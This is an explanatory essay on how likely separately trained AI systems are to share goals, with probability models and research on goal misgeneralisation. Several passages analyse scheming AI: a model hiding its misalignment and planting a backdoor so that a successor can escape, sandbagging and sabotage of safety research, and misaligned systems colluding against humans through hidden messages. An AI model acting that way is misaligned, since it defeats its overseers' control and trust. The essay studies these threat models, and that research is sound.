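# How likely separately trained AI systems are to end up with the same goals

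## What the question is and the two ways goals could match

Training shapes what an AI system pursues as well as what it can do. Two systems trained separately, whether by different developers or by the same one, may pursue quite different things or nearly the same thing. The match probability is the probability that two training runs produce goals that count as the same. It matters to anyone who hopes that a world with many AI systems would be safe because the systems would hold one another in check. In Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Holden Karnofsky writes that counting on this would make him very nervous, partly because systems from many different places could still have much in common in their aims.

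### Training runs, recipes and seeds

A training run is the complete process that turns an untrained or partly trained model into a trained one. The model is a neural network with many adjustable numbers called weights, which the run changes step by step to improve the model's performance on a training objective. The recipe is everything the developer chooses for the run: the data, the architecture (the layout of the network), the algorithm, the objective and the settings. The recipe leaves some things to chance, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, and a number called the seed fixes these random choices. Two runs with the same recipe but different seeds start from different weights and can produce models that behave differently.

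Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are usually trained in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a large body of text. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, for example through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's outputs and the algorithm makes the kinds they favour more likely. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) assume the same two stages for much more capable systems.

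*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an account in which pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas, or characters it can adopt, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the "Assistant", with its own goals and values. If that account is right, two developers who pretrain on much the same text begin post-training with much the same characters. The open question is how similar their final Assistants will be.

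### One reward, several goals

Training can leave an agent's goal undecided. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in computer-generated mazes and rewarded it for reaching a yellow diagonal line. An agent that seeks yellow things and an agent that seeks lines collect the same reward in those mazes, so it is impossible to tell from the training scores which goal an agent has learned. The two agents behave differently only in a new maze that contains a yellow gem and a red line.

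Which goal the agent ends up with depends partly on inductive bias, a training method's tendency to find some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. It also depends partly on chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* that changing only the random seed can change the agent's preference in a simplified maze.

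If the designer wanted an agent that finds lines and the agent heads for the gem, the agent shows goal misgeneralisation. It competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that fitted the training but that the designer did not intend. An agent that gets stuck in a corner doesn't count, because it has lost its skill and its failure reveals little about its goal. Langosco and colleagues call the reward function the designer trained on, R, the intended objective. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little of R in the new environment but acts capably, as if it were maximising some other reward R′, its behavioural objective.

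To make "as if" precise, they compare two explanations of the path the agent takes. One supposes that the agent pursues some reward function, and averages the probability of the path over all the candidate reward functions, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand. The other supposes that the agent follows a fixed pattern of behaviour without any goal, and averages over such patterns in the same way. If the goal-directed explanation gives the observed paths the higher probability, the agent counts as pursuing a goal. Bayes' rule then indicates which one:

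P(R′ | path) ∝ P(path | R′) × P(R′)

A goal is more credible the better it predicts the path and the more plausible it was at the start. The result is a probability for each candidate goal, and several may remain plausible. In another of the researchers' experiments, which used a video game called CoinRun, the agent's behaviour fitted both "move right" and "go to the tall wall at the end", and they needed further tests to favour the first. Two systems can therefore behave alike in every test so far and still have different goals.

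Shah, Varma and colleagues stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the designer's specification is correct. The CoinRun agent got its reward for reaching the coin, as intended, but during training the coin always lay at the end of the level, and the agent learned to go to the end of the level. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses this case to distinguish goal misgeneralisation from goal misspecification, where the training objective itself fails to capture what people want.

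If the training objective is misspecified, every run that uses it trains on the same mistake. If the objective is correct but several goals fit it, separate runs may or may not learn the same goal. Developers can reduce this ambiguity by changing the training data. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for the coin far more reliably. Where the data fit several goals, they expect inductive bias to mostly determine which one an agent learns, and to favour goals that rest on simpler features or that bring reward more often.

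### Final and instrumental goals

A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that some instrumental goals would help with almost any final goal. An agent that wants something to happen in the future usually has a reason to keep existing until then and to stop others from changing what it wants. So two systems that both resist shutdown may have entirely different final goals. The match probability is the probability that systems share final goals, and shared instrumental behaviour is weak evidence of that.

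Training can blur the line between instrumental and final goals. In a third game from Langosco and colleagues, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. Chests outnumbered keys in training. When the researchers made keys outnumber chests, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the spare keys brought it no reward. Collecting keys, which was useful only for opening chests, had come to work like a final goal. Ngo and colleagues suggest that the same could happen with resources, since so many real tasks require a system to acquire them that training might keep reinforcing the behavior of acquiring them. If it did, a convergent instrumental goal would become a common final goal.

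Near-identical goals are final goals so alike that their differences don't matter for the purpose at hand. An indexical goal refers to its holder, as in "that I have power". Two systems with exactly the same indexical goal want different things, because each wants the power for itself.

### In what sense current models have goals

A chess program can have a goal without any human-like desire. Karnofsky, in Cold Takes, gives the example of Deep Blue, which aimed at checkmate in the sense that it worked out where its possible moves would lead and favoured those that made checkmate more likely. Ngo and colleagues use a similar idea. They describe a system as planning towards internally-represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether the behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. They leave open how far existing networks do this, and expect it to become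 much more common.

A language model's goals are harder to infer than an animal's. An observer can assume that an animal wants food or safety and work out from its actions what it believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that with a language model, the observer is unsure of both the goals and the beliefs. Whether such models have drives, and which ones, remains contested.

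The most direct evidence comes from *Goal Encoding in LLMs* by Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026). They count an internal state as a goal if the model commits to it before acting, can carry it out by different means, and maintains it while acting. They gave a coding model lists of two to four small programming tasks and looked for a state that encoded the next task. They found one in the outputs of 122 attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. A readout from these heads correctly described the coming operation more than 90% of the time, three tokens (small units of text) before the model began writing the code for it. When they transplanted the state into a program in another language, the model carried out the same operation there in about 87% of cases. The scoring was lenient because they counted partial agreement as success.

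These are goals in a limited sense. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the task from the prompt and comparing it with the progress so far, rather than carrying the goal forward as it writes. When they altered what the attention heads read from the task description, the model switched to a different task partway through. A goal that the model takes from the prompt is a task goal. Two models will share a task goal whenever a user gives them the same instructions, so the match is not evidence about what goals their training instilled.

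For current language models, "goal" can only mean a tendency to favour certain outcomes consistently across many situations, beyond what the prompt asks for. It is unsettled whether any such tendency amounts to a final goal. Any estimate of how likely today's models are to share goals is about these tendencies, and applying it to future systems with firmer goals requires a further assumption.

### Shared causes and coincidence

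Two training runs can arrive at the same goal in two ways. The first is through a shared cause, which is anything that acts on both runs and pushes them towards that goal, such as common data, copied methods or the same inductive bias. Errors by human raters can be a shared cause. Ngo and colleagues argue that if supervisors regularly reward answers on the basis of false beliefs, a system may learn to be as convincing as possible instead of truthful. They describe this as a way for one system to go wrong, but the same errors would push every run that relies on those raters in the same direction. Developers who copy a competitor's successful methods add to homogeneity, the degree to which the AI systems in use at one time resemble each other in a stated respect.

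The second way is for separate training runs to arrive at the same goals by chance. Two strangers can pick the same number without influencing each other or sharing a reason for the choice. How often that happens depends on how many numbers they choose from and whether they favour some over others.

The difference between these routes is easy to miss because "independent" has two meanings. In ordinary speech, two training runs are independent if different teams carry them out and neither uses the other's work. In statistics, two outcomes are independent if learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. Runs that are independent in the ordinary sense rarely have statistically independent outcomes.

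For example, suppose that only two recipes exist for the maze agent, with invented numbers for their results. Recipe A produces an agent that seeks yellow things in 90% of runs and one that seeks lines in the other 10%, and recipe B does the reverse. An observer knows that two teams used the same recipe but has no idea which, and so gives each agent a 50% chance of seeking yellow. If the first agent turns out to seek yellow, recipe A becomes 90% likely, and the probability that the second agent also seeks yellow rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The outcomes are statistically dependent even though the teams never spoke and their seeds had no connection. If each team had instead picked its recipe by its own coin toss, the probability would have stayed at 0.5 after the first result.

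The probability of a match is therefore 0.82 with a shared recipe and 0.5 without one. The 0.5 comes from coincidence alone, and it is this high only because the example allows two goals. The shared recipe adds the other 0.32.

Copies of one trained model come from a single training run, even if the developer serves them to millions of users, and they agree because they have the same weights. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, let five models choose which goals to pursue in a learning task and found distinct patterns across models but little variability across instances of the same model. The agreement among instances has no bearing on the match probability. Two models that different teams post-train from one pretrained model are an intermediate case, because the post-training runs are separate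 but the common starting point is a very large shared cause.

### The usual view, and the order of an estimate

The usual view is that similar training might well give AI systems similar goals. Karnofsky, in Cold Takes, suggests that common methods could consistently produce systems that seek "digital representations of human approval". People who hold the usual view also think that goals are too unlikely to match by coincidence for anyone to plan around it.

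The chance that two separately trained systems end up with the same goal by coincidence depends on how many goals are possible and how often training produces each one. Bostrom writes that artificial agents may have "an enormous range of possible final goals", and if training runs were spread evenly over such a range, two of them would almost never produce the same goal. But his thesis is only about which goals an intelligent agent could have, and he thinks a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build into a system than human-like values. If training favours a small set of goals, coincidental matches become less rare.

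The first step in making an estimate is to decide what it is for, because that determines how similar two goals must be to count as a match. The next is to calculate how often training runs with nothing in common would meet that standard by chance. The third is to list what the runs in question do share and judge which shared features could affect their final goals. Experiments then test that judgement. Repeating one training recipe with new seeds shows how much goals vary when nearly everything else is the same, and comparing models from different developers shows how much their goals still agree when the recipes differ. The last step is to combine the chance figure with this evidence into a single probability and a range around it.

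## Deciding how alike two goals must be

How similar two goals must be to count as a match depends on what the estimate is for. Two systems may have goals similar enough that they would side with each other against humans, but too different for either to be content with the other in charge. The probability of a match can therefore be high under one standard and tiny under another.

### Whether one system would help another without a deal

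The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has studied scheming, in which an AI system pretends during training to share its developer's aims so that it can gain power later. In the usual account, the schemer behaves well so that training won't change its goals, and its plan works only if those goals last through training, escape and takeover. Carlsmith points out that a schemer has less reason to protect its goals if other systems will have the same ones anyway.

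He imagines two future models, GPT-6 and GPT-8. GPT-6 gets a chance to hide a backdoor in some code, and GPT-8 could later use that backdoor to escape. GPT-6 can't influence what GPT-8 will want. But suppose GPT-6 cares about "data-structure X", a stand-in for whatever odd thing it learned to value, and is confident that GPT-8 will care about it too because their architectures and training data are so similar. GPT-6 then has a reason to plant the backdoor and hide its own misalignment, even without a promise of anything in return.

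Carlsmith adds a weaker version, in which the two models' values need only be closer to each other than to human values, because GPT-6 is choosing between a future that AI systems control and one that humans control. Suppose GPT-6 rates a future run on its own goals at 100, one run by GPT-8 at 20 and one run by humans at 5, and expects 0 if the plot fails. It gains from planting the backdoor whenever the chance of success exceeds 25%, because 0.25 × 20 = 5, its rating of the human-run future. If GPT-8 had exactly the same goals, a chance above 5% would be enough. Closer goals make a system willing to take bigger risks to help another, but there is no exact degree of similarity at which help begins.

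By default, Carlsmith expects GPT-6's values to be much more similar to those of GPT-8, or of a rival laboratory's model trained in a similar way, than to those of any given human. But he notes that different sorts of training may shape AI motivations strongly, in which case AI values might diverge more than people are used to seeing among humans. He considers similar values one of the most worrying of the less usual routes to scheming, though more speculative than the usual account. A schemer that relied on this route wouldn't need to preserve its own goals, so it might behave differently in training, underperforming on purpose or starting sabotage early even if the lost reward led training to change it.

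### Whether all systems are aligned or misaligned together

Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, is instead concerned mostly with whether AI systems are similarly aligned. He expects advanced systems to be very similar, mainly because developers will reuse or copy whatever worked first. If he is right, the systems in use will either all be aligned or all be misaligned, to about the same degree.

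He thinks this has several consequences. Humans with aligned systems would be unlikely to end up fighting a coalition of misaligned ones, since the two sorts would rarely exist at the same time. Similar systems would coordinate easily, which would make disasters from failed bargaining between AIs less likely but also mean fewer warning signs. Deceptive systems could wait for the best moment and turn on humans together, leaving no small early failure to learn from. The alignment of the first advanced system would be critical, because later systems would probably turn out the same way.

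Rohin Shah, the first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, disputes much of this. He thinks it is misguided to call AI systems homogeneous without saying in what respect. He expects them to share algorithms but differ in the data developers use to fine-tune them, and he thinks alignment depends heavily on fine-tuning. Hubinger replies that once a system is general enough, fine-tuning only points it at a task and does not change whether it is really trying to do what people ask. Shah does expect systems to be alike in alignment, but his reason is that people will work to make them all safe.

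Shah objects that Hubinger's argument about coordination proves too much, since humans are structurally very similar and still fail to cooperate. He adds that even identical systems could come into conflict if their goals are indexical, meaning that the goals refer to whoever holds them. Hubinger accepts that AI systems will have some indexical goals, at least where they serve users who have them. His main point is that aligned systems would never have to bargain with misaligned ones, and he sees most of the danger in that kind of bargaining.

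Shah and Hubinger also disagree about warning signs. Shah lists several ways people might learn that their systems are deceptive. An incompetent system might bungle its plan, a system facing replacement might gamble on a plan it knows is unlikely to work, researchers might demonstrate the deception, or another AI system might expose it. He says homogeneity makes only the last of these less likely. Hubinger thinks it also makes the first two less likely, because a joint defection is harder to bungle and a system has less reason to gamble when its replacement has similar goals. Part of the dispute is over what counts as a warning. Shah includes deception that researchers find during training, while Hubinger has in mind a deployed system that does obvious harm.

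Hubinger's central claim requires only that systems be alike in whether they are aligned, which is a much lower standard than having the same goals. A system whose only goal is to make paperclips and one whose only goal is to make staples have different goals, but both are misaligned. Suppose that each of two systems independently has a 30% chance of being misaligned. The probability that both are misaligned or both are aligned is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, even if no two misaligned systems ever have the same goal. For ten such systems, the probability that all are misaligned or all are aligned falls to about 3%, so a claim about every system in use still depends on strong shared causes.

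Some of the further consequences require two systems to have similar goals, beyond both being aligned or both being misaligned. The paperclip system has no reason to welcome the staple system as its replacement, so Hubinger's reply about replacement works only if their goals are similar. When Shah asks him why misaligned systems would have similar goals, Hubinger points to copied systems and similar training, which is evidence about their goals rather than about whether they are aligned. Aligned systems can also have different goals. Two assistants that faithfully serve rival companies are both aligned with their users but may have to bargain hard with each other.

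### Whether a system would mind being replaced

An early misaligned system may be too weak to seize power, and its developer will soon replace it with a stronger one. How bad this is for the early system's goals depends on what the successor will do with the world. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers whether humans could exploit this. It opens with an invented example in which a misaligned model, CoCo-Q, has no realistic chance of taking over in March 2028, but its successor, CoCo-R, does take over. The paper proposes a deal in which the developer donates money to a foundation that will further CoCo-Q's interests, and in return CoCo-Q reveals its misalignment, stops sabotaging safety research and helps make later systems safe.

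Whether CoCo-Q accepts depends on its alternatives. If it refuses, it keeps influence over the future only through a successor that gains power and then does something to further CoCo-Q's goals. The successor might do so because CoCo-Q had secretly influenced its training to make it share those goals, or because it chose to repay a favour. It might also have similar goals by default, which Redwood Research calls convergence.

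Even a modest chance that its successor shares its goals could lead an AI to refuse a small deal from humans. Suppose CoCo-Q thinks its successor has a 40% chance of taking over, and that a takeover would be worth 100 to CoCo-Q if their goals match and nothing if they don't. Humans offer a deal worth 5, and a human-run future without a deal is worth nothing to CoCo-Q. If q is the probability that the goals match, refusing is worth 0.4 × 100 × q, so CoCo-Q does better by refusing whenever q is above 12.5%.

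Redwood Research finds it hard to say how likely convergence is, but gives reasons to expect little of it. Convergence is basically ruled out if each system wants power for itself, because such a system gains nothing when a successor gets power for its own use. It is also unlikely if many different goals produce good performance in training and each system ends up with a random one. Developers could make it even less likely by changing the training data between generations.

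A further reason is that a system may be unsure what it would value after careful reflection, and so less sure that another system would end up valuing the same thing. One reader of the Redwood Research post objects that uncertainty about one's own values needn't imply that other systems' values differ. The reader is right about the logic, because the chance of a match also depends on whether the systems' conclusions share a cause. A system might think reflection is equally likely to lead it to value A or B. If its successor would follow the same line of thought to the same conclusion, they are certain to match. If each conclusion were a separate coin toss, they would match only half the time, even though the system is just as unsure of its own values.

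A later post, *a taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned ais*, also assumes that an early system cannot be confident its successors will share its values. It adds that a system might act as if it had different goals when it gets different prompts, works on different kinds of task or runs at different times. The post's author thinks simple deals with such a system are still possible. But the system may not have a single goal to compare with another system's, so any comparison has to specify the situations in which it holds.

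### When two utility functions express the same goal

A utility function makes a goal precise by giving every possible outcome a number. An agent that follows it prefers the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the numbers for that option's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each outcome is. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that any agent whose preferences satisfy four conditions behaves as if it followed such a function.

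The numbers have no fixed unit or zero point, much like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Two utility functions express exactly the same preferences if

u_B = c × u_A + k, with c greater than 0.

Suppose that A gives three outcomes the utilities 0, 1 and 10, and B gives them 5, 7 and 25. B's numbers are twice A's plus 5, so A and B will make the same choice between any two gambles on these outcomes. A third agent, C, gives the outcomes 0, 9 and 10. C ranks them in the same order as A and B but makes different choices between gambles. Given a choice between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst, A takes the gamble (an expected utility of 5 against 1) and C takes the middle outcome (9 against 5). Two agents can therefore rank outcomes in the same order and still have different goals.

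Reinforcement learning rewards an agent at each step, which allows more ways to write down the same goal. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) states that two reward functions rank all policies, or rules for choosing actions, alike if and only if they differ by some combination of three changes. The first multiplies every reward by a positive number. The second, potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ gives each state a number and γ is the rate at which the agent discounts the future. Over a whole run, the discounted additions cancel out apart from an amount fixed by the starting state. The third shifts reward among the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same.

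The difference between two reward functions' raw values is a poor measure of how alike their goals are. Skalse and colleagues note that a reward function multiplied by a tiny number is very close to its own negative, yet the two rank policies in opposite orders. A reward function and a large positive multiple of it are far apart, even though they express the same goal.

Separately trained systems will almost never have exactly equivalent utility functions, so an estimate needs a measure of the distance between them. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC, which removes the effects of potential shaping and converts the correlation ρ between the rewards into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). This distance runs from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for perfect opposition. An agent that moves to a policy one reward function rates at least as highly may lose reward under the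 other, and Skalse and colleagues show that a small EPIC distance doesn't guarantee that this loss is small. STARC, their own family of measures, gives both upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss. STARC distances depend on how actions change the environment, so a distance measured in one environment may not hold in another.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a STARC measure of the distance between reward functions, which runs from 0 to 1, and reports that almost all pairs are close to 0.5 apart. A distance of 0.5 is therefore typical of two unrelated goals and does not mean they are half alike.

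### Agreement on choices and loss under optimisation

Nobody can write down a language model's utility function. It is much easier to offer two systems the same set of choices and count how often they choose alike. The result depends on which choices are offered, and it should be compared with chance, since two systems that answer two-way questions at random agree half the time. Skalse and colleagues identify a deeper problem, which is that an agent that optimises a goal steers the world towards kinds of situation the test did not cover.

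The loss test asks what would happen if B got its way. It compares the best outcome that A could achieve with the outcome that B would bring about, and judges both by A's utility function:

loss to A = (u_A of A's best outcome − u_A of B's outcome) ÷ (u_A of A's best outcome − u_A of the baseline)

The baseline is an outcome A regards as worthless. A loss of 0 means A doesn't mind B being in charge, and a loss of 1 means A loses everything. Rescaling A's utilities or adding a constant to them doesn't change the loss.

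Suppose two systems manage supplies for a group of clinics. A's utility is the amount of medicine multiplied by the amount of clean water, so it values neither without the other. B values only medicine. In 95 of every 100 ordinary decisions, one option provides more medicine with the same amount of water, and both systems choose it. In the other five, more medicine means less water, and the systems disagree. For example, given a choice between 20 units of each and 22 units of medicine with 10 of water, A chooses the first (400 against 220) and B the second. A test that happened to leave out these trade-offs would find no difference between the systems.

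Now suppose each system in turn has full control of a budget that buys 100 units in total, including at least one unit each of water and medicine. A would buy 50 of each, for a utility of 2,500. B would buy 99 units of medicine and one of water, which A rates at 99. With a baseline of 0, A would lose (2,500 − 99) ÷ 2,500, or about 96%, if B had control. Under A's control, B would get 50 units of medicine instead of 99, a loss of only about half. B might therefore accept A as its replacement on terms that A would never accept from B.

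The example reflects a more general problem. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models an agent that maximises a goal covering only some of the things a person values. If the process settles down, everything the goal leaves out ends at its lowest possible level, because the agent keeps moving resources from those things to the ones the goal covers.

A goal can also cause great loss by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a world with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with no reward. From there it can reach an instrumental state, where it loses 1 unit of reward per step, and pass through it to a final state with a large reward M. It then returns to the common state, where it usually waits a long time for another chance.

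Let M be 100 and the chance of leaving the common state be 1% per step. Each trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. A second agent has the same rewards except that it values the instrumental state at 5. It would earn about 1.03 per step by making the trips but 5 per step by staying in the instrumental state, so it stays there forever. Under the first agent's rewards, that earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. The two reward functions differ in only one state, by an amount that is small compared with M. Marklund and colleagues prove the result only for this simple world, but they expect similar trouble wherever the best states are hard to revisit and a useful but costly state is easy to stay in.

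Carlsmith uses the term "value fragility" for the general claim that slightly different values lead to very different outcomes when agents optimise them intensely. He considers it an open question and wants more rigorous study of when it holds. Intensity matters because agents with similar goals tend to act alike when their options are limited. The clinics' managers did almost the same things until one of them controlled the whole budget. The loss may also be small if A can get most of what it wants from a small share of resources and B leaves it that share. A loss figure is therefore incomplete without a statement of how much power B has.

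Value fragility could undermine the weaker version of the GPT-6 case. GPT-8's values may be closer to GPT-6's than human values are, but if a future run by GPT-8 is still almost worthless to GPT-6, that closeness gives GPT-6 little reason to take risks. The useful comparison is between how much GPT-6 would lose under GPT-8 and how much it would lose under humans. For replacement, what matters is how much the older system would lose, compared with whatever humans offer it. Whether two systems share an alignment status depends on how much humans would lose under each, so the systems needn't be compared with each other.

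### Shared means and goals that refer to the holder

Counting a shared instrumental goal as a shared final goal makes systems look more alike than they are. Suppose a test has 100 questions with two options each, and 80 of them offer a choice between more and fewer resources, or between staying in operation and shutting down. Two systems with unrelated final goals could agree on all 80. If they also agree on half of the remaining 20, as would be expected by chance, their overall agreement is 90%. A better test keeps resources and survival equal across the options and varies only what the system achieves with them.

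Some AI systems might value power for its own sake, as a final goal. Carlsmith notes that people often seek power without a clear idea of what they want it for, and he thinks AI systems might conceivably do the same, though he warns against reading too much into the human case. Even if two systems both had this goal, they could still be rivals.

Goals such as gaining power or reward are usually indexical, meaning that what they refer to depends on who holds them. Two copies of a program may both contain the instruction "maximise the resources that I control". This instruction doesn't assign utilities to outcomes until "I" is specified, and because "I" means a different copy in each case, the two copies have different utility functions. The same is true of systems that each seek their own reward signal. Their answers to a questionnaire would match perfectly, because each would say that it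 wants more power or reward for itself.

An evaluator can avoid this error by replacing "I" with the system's name before comparing the goals. Systems with indexical goals don't have to conflict, however. If what each one wants takes few resources, both can be satisfied, and Hubinger expects copies of one system to cooperate well even if their goals are indexical.

What a system counts as itself also matters. Carlsmith considers a system that wants itself to survive, whatever values it ends up with. If such a system liked paperclips, it might still work for a later version that preferred staples, because it would regard that version as itself. He sees no strong reason to expect training to produce this goal, but if it did, a system could welcome its replacement even if the two had quite different goals for the world.

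### Cooperation between systems with different goals

Even if AI systems are unlikely to share goals, they won't necessarily keep one another in check. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Thane Ruthenis criticises the plan of playing misaligned systems off against each other, arguing that superintelligent systems could cooperate against humans without sharing any goals. Because good reasoners reach similar conclusions, each system could predict the others' decisions, and they might settle on a joint plan without communicating. They could also hide messages in ordinary text, or show each other their code and build a successor that pursues a weighted sum of their utility functions, which would partly satisfy each one's goals.

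Ruthenis thinks his conclusion holds even without these exotic methods. Powerful parties can negotiate faster and more often among themselves than with weaker ones, so their deals tend to leave the weaker ones out. He compares humans to a tribe that tries to set two colonising nations against each other while the nations' diplomats, who understand each other far better, quietly agree to divide its land.

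Commenters on *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* challenge the comparison. One points out that colonial powers often fought each other and that some tribes did better than others partly because of the allies they chose. That commenter also expects partially aligned systems to form a natural coalition around humanity. Another argues that developers could run an AI system as a service that handles one request at a time and keeps no memory of it, which would leave the system little opportunity to negotiate.

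Carlsmith takes cooperation between AI systems seriously but doubts that it would be easy for the first systems somewhat more capable than humans. A neural network would have to be able to change its own weights to make a promise that another system could verify in its code. The other system would need methods good enough to read the promise in those weights, and both would probably have to keep such methods secret from humans. He considers these strong assumptions.

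Timing is a further obstacle, because GPT-6 would have to plant the backdoor before GPT-8 existed, and GPT-8 could then use it without giving anything back. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggests that the systems could solve this with a decision theory under which GPT-6 helps only if it predicts that GPT-8 will repay it, and GPT-8 repays because it understands that the help depended on that prediction. Redwood Research thinks an early system would generally do better to trade with humans, who already exist and can agree on terms in advance. Carlsmith suspects that Yudkowsky is confident because he pictures systems vastly more capable than people. He isn't sure that AI systems with different goals would see an alliance against humans as the obvious choice while humans still hold most of the power.

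## Calculating the probability from chance alone

The probability from chance alone is how likely two systems would be to end up with the same goal if each system's goal were drawn independently at random from the goals that training tends to produce. This probability is tiny only if training can produce many different goals and none of them is very likely.

### The formula for two systems

The calculation begins by sorting every goal that training could produce into classes, so that two goals in the same class count as the same for the purpose at hand. Let p(g) be the probability that a run produces a goal in class g. If the draws are independent, both runs land in class g with probability p(g) × p(g). The systems match if they land in the same class, whichever one it is, so the match probability is the sum over all the classes:

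match probability = Σ p(g)²

If training produces three kinds of goal with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the probability that two separately trained systems end up with the same kind is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. With N equally likely kinds, the probability is N × (1/N)² = 1/N, so with a thousand kinds, two systems match one time in a thousand.

A match is least likely when all classes are equally probable. If two classes have unequal probabilities a and b, replacing both with their average lowers the sum of squared probabilities by (a − b)²/2. The same is true of birthdays in a group of any size. *A generalization of the Birthday problem and the chromatic polynomial* (2011) notes that a shared birthday becomes more likely if some dates are more common than others. The number of possible goals therefore sets only a lower limit on the match probability.

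If the most common goal has probability m, the probability that two systems match is between m² and m. It is at least m² because that is the chance that both have the most common goal. It is at most m because, whatever goal the first system has, the second has no more than an m chance of having it too.

These results assume that both runs draw from the same distribution of goals. If the runs use recipes that favour different goals, the probability of a match is found by multiplying each goal's probability under one recipe by its probability under the other, then adding the products. In the earlier maze example, agents from recipes A and B would match in 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases, compared with 50% if coin tosses had decided both goals.

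### A model with twenty features

Suppose a goal consists of 20 independent yes/no features, such as whether the system cares about the distant future or values human approval. If yes and no are equally likely for each feature, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely goals, and the chance that two systems have the same goal is 1 in 1,048,576.

Now suppose training makes one answer more likely than the other. If the more likely answer has probability q, two systems agree on that feature with probability q² + (1 − q)², and on all 20 features with probability [q² + (1 − q)²]²⁰.

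| Odds for each feature | Agree on one feature | Agree on all 20 | Agree on at least 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50% | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.02% |
| 70/30 | 58% | about 1 in 54,000 | 0.2% |
| 90/10 | 82% | 1.9% | 27% |
| 99/1 | 98% | 67% | 99% |

The same 1,048,576 goals are possible in every row. At 90/10, two systems match as often as they would if there were only 53 equally likely goals, even though the most common goal turns up in only 12% of runs. The last column applies a looser standard. If up to two differences out of 20 are harmless for the purpose at hand, the chance of a match at 90/10 rises from 1.9% to 27%.

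The result also depends on the number of features. With 1,000 independent features at 99/1 each, the probability of a complete match is about 1 in 500 million. Matches are more likely if features are correlated. Suppose the 20 coin-toss features fall into four groups of five, and all five features in a group always take the same value. Then there are only 16 possible goals, and two systems match one time in 16. Nobody knows how many features of an AI system's goals vary independently, so we can't use the model to calculate a probability for real systems.

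### More than two systems

With several systems, it matters whether the question is about some pair or about all of them. The first is the birthday problem. If N goals are equally likely, the probability that at least two of n systems match is

1 − (1 − 1/N) × (1 − 2/N) × … × (1 − (n − 1)/N)

*Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) works this out for 365 equally likely birthdays. Two people share a birthday with probability 0.27%, but the probability that at least one pair does is 2.7% among five people, 11.7% among ten, 50.7% among 23 and above 99.9% among 70. The University of Washington's *Birthday "Paradox" Notes* attribute people's surprise at this partly to thinking "a bit selfishly". Each person in a group of 23 belongs to only 22 of its 253 pairs.

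Some children's names are more common than others. Parents can choose from a huge range, but *Happy pbirthday class of 2016* (2017) calculates a 34% chance that at least two of 26 schoolchildren born in Berlin in 2016 share a first name. About 800 equally common names would give the same chance.

The probability that all n systems match is Σ p(g)ⁿ, which is usually far smaller than the probability that at least two of them match. With N equally likely goals, it is 1 in Nⁿ⁻¹. For instance, the probability that three people all share a birthday is 1 in 365², or 1 in 133,225. *The Birthday Problem and Zero-Error List Codes* (2018) covers the case in between, where some group of a given size within a larger population shares a birthday. It relates the probability to the Rényi entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution is spread. For a group of k, this measure depends on Σ p(g)ᵏ, and the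 most common outcomes dominate that sum more as k grows.

In the 20-feature model with ten systems, the two questions have very different answers:

| Odds for each feature | Some pair among ten matches | All ten match |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | about 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 2¹⁸⁰ |
| 90/10 | about 47% | about 1 in 1.4 billion |
| 99/1 | almost certain | 13% |

At 90/10, chance alone matters for the risk that any two systems might team up, but it is negligible for the risk that all ten would share a goal.

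### Goals as directions

Yes/no features leave out how strongly a system cares about each thing. Suppose instead a system scores outcomes on d separate measures and adds up the scores, giving each measure a positive or negative weight. As with utilities, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the goal, so each goal corresponds to a direction in d-dimensional space.

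Two systems then count as matching if the angle between their arrows is no more than some limit θ. If all directions are equally likely and θ is no more than 90°,

match probability ≤ ½ × (sin θ)ᵈ⁻¹

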